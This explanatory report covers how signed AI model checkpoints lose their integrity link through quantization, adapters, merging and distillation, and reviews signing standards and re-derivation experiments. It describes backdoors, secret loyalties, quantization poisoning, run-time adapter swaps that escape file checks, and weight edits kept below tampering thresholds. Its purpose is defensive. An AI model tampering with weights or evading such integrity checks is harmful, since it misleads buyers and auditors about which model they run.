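# Quantization, adapters, merging and distillation: keeping a deployed AI model tied to its signed checkpoint

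## What does a hash prove about a model, and where does the match break before deployment?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Developers save the weights to disk during and at the end of training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. The checkpoint that matters for custody is the full-precision one that the developer signs before handing the model over. Full precision today mostly means 16 bits per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes.

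Many users run a derived model instead of that file. Someone makes a derived model from the checkpoint by storing its weights in fewer bits, adding a small set of extra weights, averaging it with other models, or training a new model to imitate it. Each of these steps is a transformation, and whoever carries it out (the developer, a host, a contractor or a volunteer) is the transforming party. Transformations are routine and make models cheaper to run or better at one job, and for most purposes nobody minds that the weights have changed. They become a problem when a buyer needs to know that the model in use is the one somebody examined, because the usual check, a signed hash, matches only a file that has not changed at all.

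### What a signed hash establishes

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, reads a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Flipping a single bit anywhere in a 14-gigabyte file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. Two files with the same hash are therefore identical for all practical purposes. If the hashes differ, they don't show whether the files differ by one harmless bit or have nothing in common.

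A signature ties a hash to its signer. The developer signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that it hasn't changed. Large models are stored as many files, so in practice the developer signs a list of hashes, one per file. Google launched a model-signing library with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. When it announced the first stable version, Google said the aim was to let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created.

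Tying weights to a training run also requires an attestation, which is a signed statement that a particular process took certain inputs and produced a certain output. A developer might attest that a run used training code with hash *c* and data with hash *d*, and produced weights with hash *h*. Signing the hash of the weights together with such a claim is called weight binding. A buyer who receives the weights recomputes their hash, compares it with *h* and checks the signature on the statement. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the buyer has the file that the statement describes.

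A signature doesn't prove that the description is true. A developer can sign a false account of its own training run, and if an intruder alters the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will still verify. Google says its guarantee to users assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. A valid signature also doesn't show how the weights behave. The hash gives the buyer a fixed reference, so that any finding about the model, from a safety test to a review of the training data, can be tied to one exact set of weights. An unbroken series of signed records from the training run to the model in use is called a chain of custody.

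### Why a government buyer cares which model runs

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition an attacker has chosen, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing is likely to miss it.

A secret loyalty is a model's disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without the knowledge of the model's operators, auditors and users. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this actor the "principal". The loyalty may depend on a backdoor, or it may influence many ordinary answers.

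Suppose a ministry buys a model to summarise intelligence reports. Its auditors question the model at length, examine the weights and read the training records. They will want all of that evidence because questioning alone may not be enough. According to the same position paper, it is already possible to train a loyalty into an open-weight model that auditors can miss if they see only inputs and outputs. But the training records and test results are for one checkpoint. If the host runs different weights, the audit's conclusions apply to them only as far as someone can show that the difference is harmless.

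Each transformation also gives another party access to the model. Google describes a typical application as the work of three teams, often at different companies. One trains a large general model, another trains it further for a task, and a third builds it into a product, with public or internal repositories in between. At each hand-off, an attacker could alter the weights slightly or add behaviour that only specific inputs trigger. The buyer may not know how many hand-offs there were, or where the first one took place. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of a mid-year report by Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, notes that most American open releases above 100 billion weights build on Chinese models. This is not evidence that any of these models is disloyal, but a ministry buying from a domestic supplier may receive a model derived from the checkpoint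 of a developer with whom it has no contract and whose training records it has never seen.

### What each transformation does to the weights

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. For example, with a step of 0.1, dividing the weights 0.31, -0.12, 0.08 and 0.50 by the step and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the codes 3, -1, 1 and 5. The quantized file stores these codes and the step. To run the model, the software multiplies each code by the step and gets 0.3, -0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. No weight has moved by more than 0.02, so the model barely changes. But the stored bytes are different, so the quantized file's hash is unrelated to the original file's hash.

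Rounding also destroys information. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 gives code 3. If the original weights have two decimal places, each code could have come from about ten different weights, and the four codes together from about ten thousand combinations. The rounded file alone therefore does not identify the checkpoint it came from, but someone who holds the checkpoint can round it again and see whether the codes agree.

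*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in GGUF, the file format of most quantized models for local use. The software divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale (the step of the example) instead of using one for the whole model, and packs four-bit codes two to a byte. It searches for the scale that minimizes the block's rounding error rather than reading it directly off the weights. It may also count some errors more heavily using an importance matrix, a set of calibration statistics gathered by running the model over sample text to identify which weights matter most. The codes therefore depend on settings that appear nowhere in the checkpoint, and the full list of those settings is called the recipe.

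Moderate rounding barely changes a model, but rounding to two or three bits can damage it badly. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Seven files, all low-bit versions of models with no more than four billion weights, solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the suspect files from the original weights, and every tensor (a block of the model's numbers) matched the published version, which showed that the damage came from the rounding itself and not from corruption or tampering. For one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix and holding everything else fixed raised the score at three quantization levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. A buyer therefore cannot assume that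 a faithfully derived model behaves like the checkpoint the auditors saw.

An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds something to them. In the common form, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W. (Software usually multiplies BA by a fixed factor as well.) Training adjusts only B and A, so an adapter takes relatively little computing power to train and is small enough to share as a separate file.

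Suppose the four weights from before form a matrix with rows (0.31, -0.12) and (0.08, 0.50), and an adapter consists of the column B = (0.1, 0.2) and the row A = (0.2, -0.1). The product BA has rows (0.02, -0.01) and (0.04, -0.02), and adding it to the matrix gives adapted weights of 0.33, -0.13, 0.12 and 0.48. All four differ from the originals, but with a step of 0.1 they still round to 3, -1, 1 and 5, so a quantized copy of the adapted model would be identical to a quantized copy of the base. An adapter affects the quantized model only if it changes at least some of the codes.

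Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. The simplest version is a weighted sum, W' = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂, over models of the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. If a weight is 0.31 in the first model and 0.41 in the second, an equal merge sets it to 0.36. The merged model's hash matches neither parent's. The merged weights don't identify the parents either, since 0.20 and 0.52 would also have given 0.36.

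In distillation, the developer runs one model, the teacher, over a large set of prompts and trains a second model, the student, to imitate it, typically by shrinking the gap between the probabilities the two assign to each possible next word. The student can start from random weights or another company's checkpoint, and it can have fewer layers or a different design. No part of the student's file corresponds to a part of the teacher's, and no formula converts the teacher's weights into the student's. Two students of the same teacher will also have different weights from each other.

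### From the signed checkpoint to the running model

Google recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a repository, when someone picks it for deployment and before anyone uses it in further training. These checks detect whether a file has changed since its developer signed it. But some changes on the way to deployment happen before signing and others after the last file check, so these checks don't detect them.

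A merge before release belongs to the first group. The developer finishes a training run, has auditors examine the checkpoint, averages it with a sibling checkpoint that is better at coding, and ships the result. If the developer signs the merged weights, the buyer's check succeeds, even though no single training run produced the file and its hash differs from the one in the attestation. Only the developer can disclose the merge, and unless it names the parent checkpoints and their proportions, the buyer sees only a valid signature.

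The match breaks most visibly in quantized downloads. According to Liu and Tsai, the model's developer usually signs the full-precision weights and a different party publishes the quantized file. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in August 2026, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54. The party quantizing a model often begins by converting the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF file. This breaks the match even before any rounding, because the new file lays out its bytes differently and includes other components, such as the template that formats a conversation.

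A buyer who downloads a quantized file sees its name, which usually states the quantization level, and whatever the uploader chose to write on the accompanying page. Patodiya found no record of a functional test on the registry pages or in the files' metadata. If the uploader has signed the file, the buyer also learns who published it. But a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a file with a backdoor in it, as Liu and Tsai point out, and nothing in that signature refers to the developer's signature. Recomputing the file from the checkpoint would show whether it is a faithful copy, but none of the 198 popular repositories in their census recorded everything that their strict protocol for doing so requires.

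Derived models now make up a large share of what people publish. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, puts the platform's total above 3 million public models and the number derived from Qwen above 170,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's own August count for Qwen, which was 151,448, with 180 to 210 new models a day. That pace fits the later figure. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in the same month that there were more than 300,000, perhaps because it counts models hosted elsewhere. The report that Constellation Research quotes also lists Unsloth as the third most common source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train builds of other developers' models, so a model built on one of those is at least two transformations away from the checkpoint that the original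 developer released.

Adapters are the most common type of derivative, at least for Qwen. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320 are adapters, 28,908 are fine-tuned models (someone has trained the weights further) and 9,564 are quantized. This split is rough. The quantized figure is only a third of the GGUF count in The AI Wire, so the two must differ in date or in what they include. The table also lists zero merges for all twenty organisations, which is more likely a gap in the counting than a real absence of merges.

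### Changes that no file check can catch

A host can quantize a model without downloading a quantized file. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users at once, can read a 16-bit checkpoint and convert most of its weights to eight-bit numbers as it loads them. According to vLLM's *Online Quantization*, the host needs only one setting in the launch command and no calibration data. The setting determines whether each weight matrix gets one scale or each block of 128 by 128 weights gets its own. Other options leave chosen layers unquantized, or quantize the ordinary layers differently from the "experts", which are groups of weights that a model uses only a few of at a time.

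The signed file stays unchanged on disk throughout, so an inspector who hashes it will get a match. The weights that process the user's text are unsigned and exist only in the memory of the host's processors until the server stops. AMD's *Online quantization guide*, written for a different serving engine, lists having to repeat the conversion at every restart as a drawback and recommends a ready-made quantized checkpoint where one exists. A buyer who runs its own servers can at least read the launch settings, but one who uses the model through a host's programming interface (API) sees neither the settings nor the file.

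Adapters can defeat even an inspection of memory. For an input *x*, the adapted model computes

(W + BA)*x* = W*x* + B(A*x*)

so a server can keep W exactly as it was and add the second term whenever a request calls for it. A hash of the base weights, on disk or in memory, would match the developer's signature while the user's answers came from W'. vLLM lets each request choose its adapter and processes adapted and plain requests side by side, so that two officials using the same server at the same moment may be using different models.

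The operator also doesn't have to choose the adapters in advance. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains how to load an adapter into a running server, remove it, or replace it with new weights under the same name. Replacement has a legitimate use in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where the adapter keeps changing while the server stays up. A plugin can also fetch an adapter from Hugging Face when a request first mentions it. The documentation warns that loading adapters at run time carries security risks and should not be used in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

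Other software still makes the feature part of a normal set-up. AIBrix is a platform for running vLLM on clusters of servers, and its *Lora Dynamic Loading* marks the setting that permits run-time loading as required for adapter support. Unsloth's *LoRA Hot Swapping Guide* turns the setting on in a launch command that also sets eight-bit quantization. The base model in that command is Unsloth's own copy of Meta's Llama 3.3. A host that follows the guide therefore starts from a third party's upload, rounds the weights while loading them and then adds adapters that it can swap at will.

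A user with access to a vLLM server can request a list of its models. In the documentation's example, an adapter's entry gives its name, where it came from and its parent model, but no hash. The operator typed in the parent's name. The list is useful to someone who already trusts the operator, and a careful buyer could see from it that an adapter is present. But it doesn't show which weights the adapter contains, and the operator can replace them in place without changing the name.

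Some adapters come from the model's developer rather than the host. Granite Speech and Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, two models that accept several kinds of input, include adapters meant to apply whenever the prompt contains a certain kind of material, such as audio. The developer can sign the base and the adapter together, and the match can hold for both. But the effective weights depend on the input by design, so auditors who use only text prompts don't test the adapted weights.

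The most drastic change is to replace the model entirely. A host that finds a large model expensive to run may distil it into a smaller "student" model, or serve a student that the developer has distilled. Anyone with the files would notice at once because the student is usually a fraction of the size, but API users would see little sign of the change. They can't rely on the model name, since the operator in AIBrix's example sets the name and selects the weights with separate launch options. The student may even have a valid signature from its own developer, but that signature would bind it to its own training run, not the one that the buyer's auditors reviewed.

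### Models released in low precision

Quantization does not have to break the match if a developer publishes its weights already in low precision. The signed file can then be the deployed file, and auditors can test exactly the numbers that users will run. Some developers now do this. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), which an AI agent compiled from the platform's data in July, includes a model with 27 billion weights at one bit each. Its file is 3.9 gigabytes, compared with 54 gigabytes for the same weights at 16 bits. AMD's guide also allows for models whose only published checkpoint is in an eight-bit format.

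More often the developer releases full-precision weights first and adds official quantized versions later. Tencent did so within eleven days for its model Hy3, according to the *Release Report*. Quantized versions can be downloaded more often than the original. Ornith, a coding model from DeepReinforce, had 1.14 million downloads of its main release and another 1.79 million of its GGUF version, according to the same report. A developer that makes its own quantized files can sign them with the same key as the checkpoint, and a buyer who trusts the developer for one can reasonably trust it for the other. The buyer still relies on the developer's word that the quantized file came from the checkpoint, but this takes much less trust than relying on an unknown volunteer. For a ministry that has audited the quantized file itself, that reliance may hardly matter.

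Releasing a model in low precision removes the most common reason for a host to change the weights, which is to save memory, but the host can still change them. AMD's guide, for example, describes using load-time quantization to try a four-bit format on the expert layers of a model that ships in eight-bit form, without building a new checkpoint. A host can also attach an adapter to an eight-bit model. The signed file is the running model only if the developer publishes weights small enough to use as they are and the host loads them without converting them or adding anything. A hash of the file cannot show whether the host loaded it that way.

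## What do signing standards record about a model that has been changed?

A developer that publishes its own quantized files can sign them with the same software it uses for the checkpoint. The signing library from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer follows OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. OMS works for models in any format, including quantized ones, but it records almost nothing about how the signer made them.

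### A signed list of files

To sign a model, the software first hashes every file in the model's folder. Besides the weights, these files usually include the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The signed statement lists each file's path and hash, according to the library's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signature goes into a separate file, which can be stored beside the others. Signing therefore doesn't change the model.

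To verify a model, the user has to know whose signature to expect. OMS accepts a company's certificate, a self-signed certificate or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a service that issues them to signers who log in through an identity provider. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives an example in which the verification command includes the expected signer's identity and the identity provider, so a valid signature from somebody else would fail the check.

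The largest user of OMS described so far is NGC, NVIDIA's catalogue of models and other software. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models there since March 2025. It signs them after training, optimising and packaging them, just before publication. The signature therefore covers the result of any optimisation but does not identify the weights before optimisation.

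For example, NVIDIA's instructions demonstrate verification on a version of DashCamNet with "pruned" in its name, which suggests that NVIDIA has removed some of its less useful weights. A user who follows the steps sees "Verification succeeded" and can be confident that the pruned model came from NVIDIA, but nothing in the check refers to the unpruned model. The same post shows a "signed" badge on a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1, where users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. A buyer can confirm that NVIDIA published those files, but would need a hash or signature from Meta to confirm that NVIDIA started from Meta's weights.

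The format lets a signer add optional metadata, and OpenSSF plans to include details such as training data sources and the hardware used. Its examples do not include a field for the parent model.

### Claims, and the buyer who decides whom to believe

OpenSSF is working on that metadata with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends OMS as the signature format and explains the purpose of signatures through a "claimant model", in which a producer, the claimant, signs claims about an AI model. The buyer first decides whether it trusts the claimant's identity, then checks the signature, and accepts the claim if it trusts the claimant and the signature is valid. If the claim later turns out to be false, the buyer trusts that claimant less.

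The paper distinguishes claims by their content. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain digest, which is roughly what an OMS signature provides today. A provenance claim states that a certain process with certain inputs produced the model. A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", because the signature proves only that A made the claim.

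Under CoSAI's rule for derived models, anyone who retrains, fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model has produced a new artifact and must sign it. A company that buys a model and quantizes it is therefore a consumer of the first model and the producer of the second, and it can include the claims it checked about the first in its claims about the second. CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. It wants consumers to verify as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads the model from disk into memory. A check at that point would still miss quantization that the server performs while loading the weights.

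CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true if the distributor only passes files on and buyers check the producer's signature. But the same paper allows a distributor to convert a model to a new format. This makes the distributor a transforming party, and the producer's signature no longer covers the converted files.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity that organisations can adopt in stages: signing a model as an opaque file, linking its signature to those of the models it depends on, and adding structured information that software can check against a policy. NVIDIA's account of NGC describes mainly the first level. A chain of signatures for a derived model requires at least the second level, and every party in the chain has to take part. CoSAI acknowledges that a buyer whose suppliers provide less can verify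 only part of a model's lineage.

The paper, which CoSAI's governing board approved in September 2025, is guidance rather than a technical standard. It does not specify which inputs a claim about quantization should list. It also mentions other manifest formats, including one in connection with Intel's Atlas project.

### Proving a publisher and proving faithful derivation

Suppose the ministry from the earlier example downloads a four-bit version of its audited model, signed by the volunteer who quantized it. The volunteer's signature, like any quantizer's, identifies who signed the file but doesn't link it to the checkpoint the developer signed.

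With a provenance claim, the volunteer would sign a statement that the file came from the checkpoint with hash *h*. This would supply the missing link between the two, but users would still have to trust the volunteer, because a dishonest quantizer can sign a false claim about the inputs as easily as a bad file.

Such a claim still has some value because it turns a vague description on a download page into a specific statement that someone can later prove false. This may deter the quantizer from lying if it is a contractor with a reputation and a contract to lose. It will do much less to deter an anonymous uploader who can open a new account.

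To check that a published file was faithfully derived from a signed checkpoint, Liu and Tsai argue, someone has to quantize the checkpoint again and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. This works only if repeating the process honestly always produces exactly the same bytes. Otherwise, the hashes could differ even when the published file was derived faithfully. In their trial on four repositories, the settings that publishers had disclosed were not enough to reproduce any of the common four-bit files.

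They therefore propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything that affected the result: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the execution environment (the software release, compiler, processor type and build settings) and the parts of the file that aren't weights, such as the tokenizer and the conversation template. Anyone could then repeat the quantization. The manifest would still not show that the inputs were good. If the quantizer chose an importance matrix to harm the model, the manifest would list that matrix correctly and the recomputation would match.

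The quantizer usually starts from its own 16-bit conversion, which the developer never signed. Even an accurate and complete manifest can therefore trace the model back only to that conversion. The ministry would also have to check the conversion to connect the model to the developer's signature.

### A draft record for quantization

The most detailed published format for recording a quantization step is in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. The draft proposes signed records for the training data, the full-precision weights, quantization, deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a user could in principle follow the records from an answer back to the training data.

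The quantization record names the source model and includes the hash of its full-precision weights, the signature on those weights and the hash of the record that describes them. OMS has no such link between a quantized model and its source. The draft's hash covers the weight tensors rather than the files that contain them, so in principle it could stay the same after conversion to another file format, as long as the conversion didn't change the bytes of any tensor. Version 00 of the draft, from March 2026, requires the tensors to be in a "canonical order" but doesn't define one, so two people could hash the same weights and get different results.

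The record also contains the hash of the quantized file and each layer's hashes before and after rounding. If a recomputation did not match, the layer hashes would show where the two versions diverged.

The method and the tool come next. In the draft's example, the method is "gguf-q4_k_m", a common four-bit preset, and the tool is a numbered release of llama.cpp, the program most often used to make GGUF files. A hash of the tool's executable file accompanies its name. Liu and Tsai point out that this hash identifies the executable but doesn't describe it. Someone with a copy can use the hash to confirm that it is the same file, but someone with a different type of processor can't use it to work out how to build an equivalent.

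There is no field for an importance matrix, so files made with and without one would have identical entries for source, method and tool. But the files can perform very differently, as Patodiya's tests showed.

In the remaining fields, the quantizer reports how far rounding moved each layer's weights, as the largest absolute error and the mean squared error. In the example from the previous section, rounding moved the four weights by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0, so the largest error is 0.02 and the mean squared error is 0.000225. Sharif suggests that unusually high errors in a layer may be a sign of tampering, and that software should reject files whose errors exceed a limit. The draft leaves each implementation to choose its own limits.

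The draft's sample entry shows how little testing these fields have had. It gives a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, which can't both be right. If no weight moves by more than 0.0012, the mean squared error can't exceed 0.0012 squared, or 0.00000144. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but any software that checked them for consistency would reject the example.

Error limits have a deeper weakness. They must allow for ordinary rounding, so they can miss deliberate changes that are no larger. GGUF gives each small block of weights its own step, the gap between adjacent values a weight can take. Suppose the coarsest block in a layer has a step of 0.1, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.05, and another block has a step of 0.02, so rounding can move its weights by up to 0.01. If someone shifts a code in the second block by one step, the error is at most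 0.03. The layer's limit must allow errors of up to 0.05, so the change passes, and it barely affects the mean error over millions of weights.

Small changes of this kind can affect a model's behaviour. Liu and Tsai edited a small group of weights in a quantized model with 1.5 billion weights, keeping every change below the threshold of their own tampering statistics. In two of three test prompts, the edits changed the model's next word to one Liu and Tsai had chosen. They used different statistics from Sharif's error limits, but they regard the draft's per-layer tolerances as the same kind of check. The result concerns only single words in a small model, but it shows that passing an error limit doesn't establish that a model was faithfully derived.

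Whoever quantizes the model also reports the quantization errors. A buyer who wants to check them needs both the source weights and the quantized file. If the buyer also had the full recipe and environment, they could recompute the file and wouldn't need error limits.

Sharif lists "quantization poisoning" among the threats the draft addresses. A poisoned model seems harmless in full precision but misbehaves once quantized. An error limit may help if the quantizer altered the codes carelessly. But if an attacker prepared the source weights, an honest quantizer can trigger the misbehaviour through ordinary rounding, and the record will look normal.

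### The checks that the draft leaves out

The draft's procedure for verifying a full chain skips the quantization record. The verifier checks the signature on an answer, retrieves the deployment record and confirms that both give the same hash for the weights in use. It then checks the signature on the record for the full-precision weights and does the same for the training data.

A quantized model's deployment record can refer to either the full-precision record or the quantization record. In the first case the verifier skips quantization, and in the second the verifier finds a quantization record where the instructions call for a full-precision one. Either way, no listed step compares the hash of the deployed weights with the hash in the quantization record or the full-precision record. A host could deploy other weights, sign a deployment record for them that refers to the genuine full-precision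 record, and pass every listed step.

This looks like an oversight. Elsewhere the draft describes verification as following the chain and checking each signature and reference, which would include the quantization record. It also describes an optional check of the deployed hash against a list of known good versions. Carefully written software could close the gap, but two programs could both follow the published steps and disagree on whether to accept the same chain.

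Version 00 of the draft has no record type for adapters or merges. Each quantization record has one source, and each deployment record has one hash for the weights. That structure doesn't fit a merge with two parents, or a server that keeps the base weights intact and applies a different adapter to each request. Sharif discusses distillation only as a way to steal or imitate a model. A developer that distilled its own model could sign the student's weights, but the draft has no place to name the teacher.

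Sharif published version 01 on 26 August 2026. Liu and Tsai, who cite that version, describe the same main elements for quantization: a source hash, a quantized hash, a tool hash and per-layer error tolerances. They find that it still has the omissions that matter most for recomputation, because it doesn't require the importance matrix or enough information to recreate the execution environment. Their account doesn't cover adapters, merges or the order of the verification steps.

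Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Version 00 lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, but this is only the author's hope. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, and the IETF, in its standard notice, asks readers to cite them only as work in progress. A government buyer that required compliance with this draft in a contract would be relying on one person's proposal.

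### Build records and inventories

Older tools from software security are more mature but less specific. One of them, in-toto, is a framework for signed statements about software. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject (the files it is about, with their digests), a predicate type and a predicate, which contains the claims about the subject. An OMS signature is an in-toto statement. The same structure could hold a list of parent models and settings, but in-toto doesn't specify what a given predicate must contain.

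SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines such a predicate for builds, describing how someone produced a file and from what. Liu and Tsai think its general fields could hold what quantization needs, with the importance matrix listed as a dependency and the compiler settings as build parameters. But SLSA has no profile for quantization, that is, no agreed set of rules that makes those entries compulsory and specifies exactly what goes in them. Without one, two quantizers could both supply valid SLSA records, and only one record might help someone repeat the work.

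CycloneDX ML-BOM, from the software-security foundation OWASP, is a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what a system contains. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean's proposal on the signing project's GitHub page, describes such inventories as covering a model's components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies. An inventory can therefore name the base model of a quantized file. Sharif objects that CycloneDX provides no cryptographic verification. That is a fair criticism of an unsigned inventory, but ralphbean's proposal treats inventories, build records and OMS signatures as in-toto statements that a producer can sign. The harder problem is that a signature doesn't show that the inventory is complete or true.

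### Checking the records at the door

All of these formats depend on someone refusing models that lack the right records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" for this. The gate checks the claims that come with a model, adapter or dataset before it enters an environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. It then admits, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reasons.

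The claims fall into two groups. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of a run, and the producer signs them as in-toto statements bound to the digest of the result. Release claims go into a CycloneDX ML-BOM and cover the model's identity, its file format, any code embedded in it, the results of security scans and tests, and the permissions it needs. Some training claims, including driver versions and random seeds, appear only as hashes, so a verifier can confirm a guess about a value but can't read the value from its hash.

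In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public repository. The checkpoint has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run when the model loads. The gate scans the files, quarantines them and lists what is missing, such as a safer format or a signed account of the model's origin. If the organisation can also load the model in an isolated environment, and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

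That would be useful against malicious code but less so against backdoors in a model's weights, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge static analysis can't fully detect. Their position paper reports no results yet. They plan to measure how many attack scenarios the gate covers, how much it slows intake, how often it blocks harmless models and how often staff have to grant exceptions.

Exceptions may be the main difficulty for quantized models. A gate that required a complete record for recomputation would have quarantined every repository in Liu and Tsai's census. The buyer would then have to quantize the checkpoint itself, pay a contractor to do it, or waive the requirement.

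The table compares what each format records about a transformation. "Optional" means that the format has room for the information but doesn't require it.

| Record | Source | Recipe | Calibration data | Execution environment | Adapter | Several parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | No | No | Only as a file in the folder | No | Only as a file in the folder | No |
| IETF draft, version 00 | Yes | Preset name | No | Tool's release and hash | No | No |
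| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| SLSA provenance | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| in-toto statement | Depends on predicate | Depends on predicate | Depends on predicate | Depends on predicate | Depends on predicate | Depends on predicate |
| Promotion gate | Optional, through the ML-BOM | Training code and settings | Optional, as a dataset | Yes, partly as hashes | Checked as a separate item | No specific claim |
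| Proposed GGUF manifest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The manifest that Liu and Tsai propose is the most demanding record in the table, but it covers only quantization. For adapters and merges, the best available option is a general format whose value depends on how carefully the producer fills it in, and which can be left nearly empty. A host can sign a base model and an adapter separately with OMS and fully comply with the specification, yet neither signature shows that the server combined that adapter with that base.

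## Can an outsider recompute a quantized model from the signed checkpoint?

A buyer who doubts a quantizer's record can repeat the quantization. It involves no training, so anyone who has the checkpoint can round it again with modest computing resources and compare the result with the published file. If the files match bit for bit, the published file is a faithful copy, whoever made it. This check, called re-derivation, has succeeded on most of the recent GGUF files researchers have tried. But it depends on settings that publishers seldom record, and it has failed on two older files for reasons that nobody has fully explained.

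### What determines the bytes of a quantized file

Liu and Tsai describe a quantized file Q as the output of a function T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

W is the full-precision weights, θ is the recipe, and C is the importance matrix, if the quantizer used one. M is the parts of the file that aren't weights, and E is the execution environment, including the compiler and processor. E is separate from the other inputs because a quantizer normally chooses a recipe to affect the model, but uses whatever compiler and processor are on their machine.

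Liu and Tsai use B = 0 as the condition that honest recomputations agree. B is 0 if all honest recomputations from the same W, θ, C and M produce the same bytes on any computer, and 1 if any two differ.

When B = 0, a mismatch proves that the published file did not come from its declared inputs. When B = 1, someone may have altered the file, or the publisher may only have used a different type of computer. To get B = 0, either the verifier copies the publisher's environment exactly, which requires a record of it, or everyone uses a setting that gives the same result in every environment.

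### Why two honest computers produce different files

Files quantized honestly from the same checkpoint can differ because of the search for each block's scale. The software calculates each candidate scale's rounding error in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Processors don't all round at the same points in the calculation, so the search can select different scales.

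Results can differ between computers because of how they round expressions of the form a × b + c. One computer multiplies, rounds the product, adds c and rounds again. Another uses a "fused multiply-add" instruction, which does both steps and rounds once at the end. Suppose both keep three significant digits and calculate 1.23 × 1.14 − 1.40. The exact product is 1.4022. The first computer rounds this to 1.40 before subtracting and gets 0, while the second gets 0.0022.

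Real processors keep more digits, so their discrepancies are much smaller. But when two candidate scales are almost tied, a discrepancy in the last digit can decide which one the software picks, and that choice affects the codes. A weight of 0.349 is 3.49 steps from zero at a scale of 0.100 and gets code 3, but at a scale of 0.099 it is 3.53 steps from zero and gets code 4. Both files were produced honestly and the two models would behave almost identically, but the files' hashes would not match.

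Liu and Tsai measured the effect on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. They quantized the same 16-bit file on an Apple M4, which has an Arm processor, and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. Each machine produced the same output in all ten repeats of every configuration, but the two machines' outputs differed for three of the four formats tested. The fourth format, Q8_0, which rounds to eight bits without searching for a scale, produced identical bytes on both machines.

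On the Arm machine, the compiler (the program that translates source code into processor instructions) fused multiply-adds by default. The standard x86 build used no fused instructions. When Liu and Tsai turned off fusing in both compilers with `-ffp-contract=off`, all four formats matched across the two machines.

In the four-bit file, about 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, mostly by very small amounts. The share of differing bytes rose with model size in repeat comparisons at 7 and 14 billion weights, although these compared two builds on the Arm machine rather than two machines. An outsider is therefore less likely to match a larger model by chance.

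Turning off fusing barely affected the model's quality in the one case tested. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. The four-bit model scored 10.744 with the default Arm build and 10.750 with fusing off, an increase of 0.006, or 0.06 per cent. That increase is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.005, so it may be chance.

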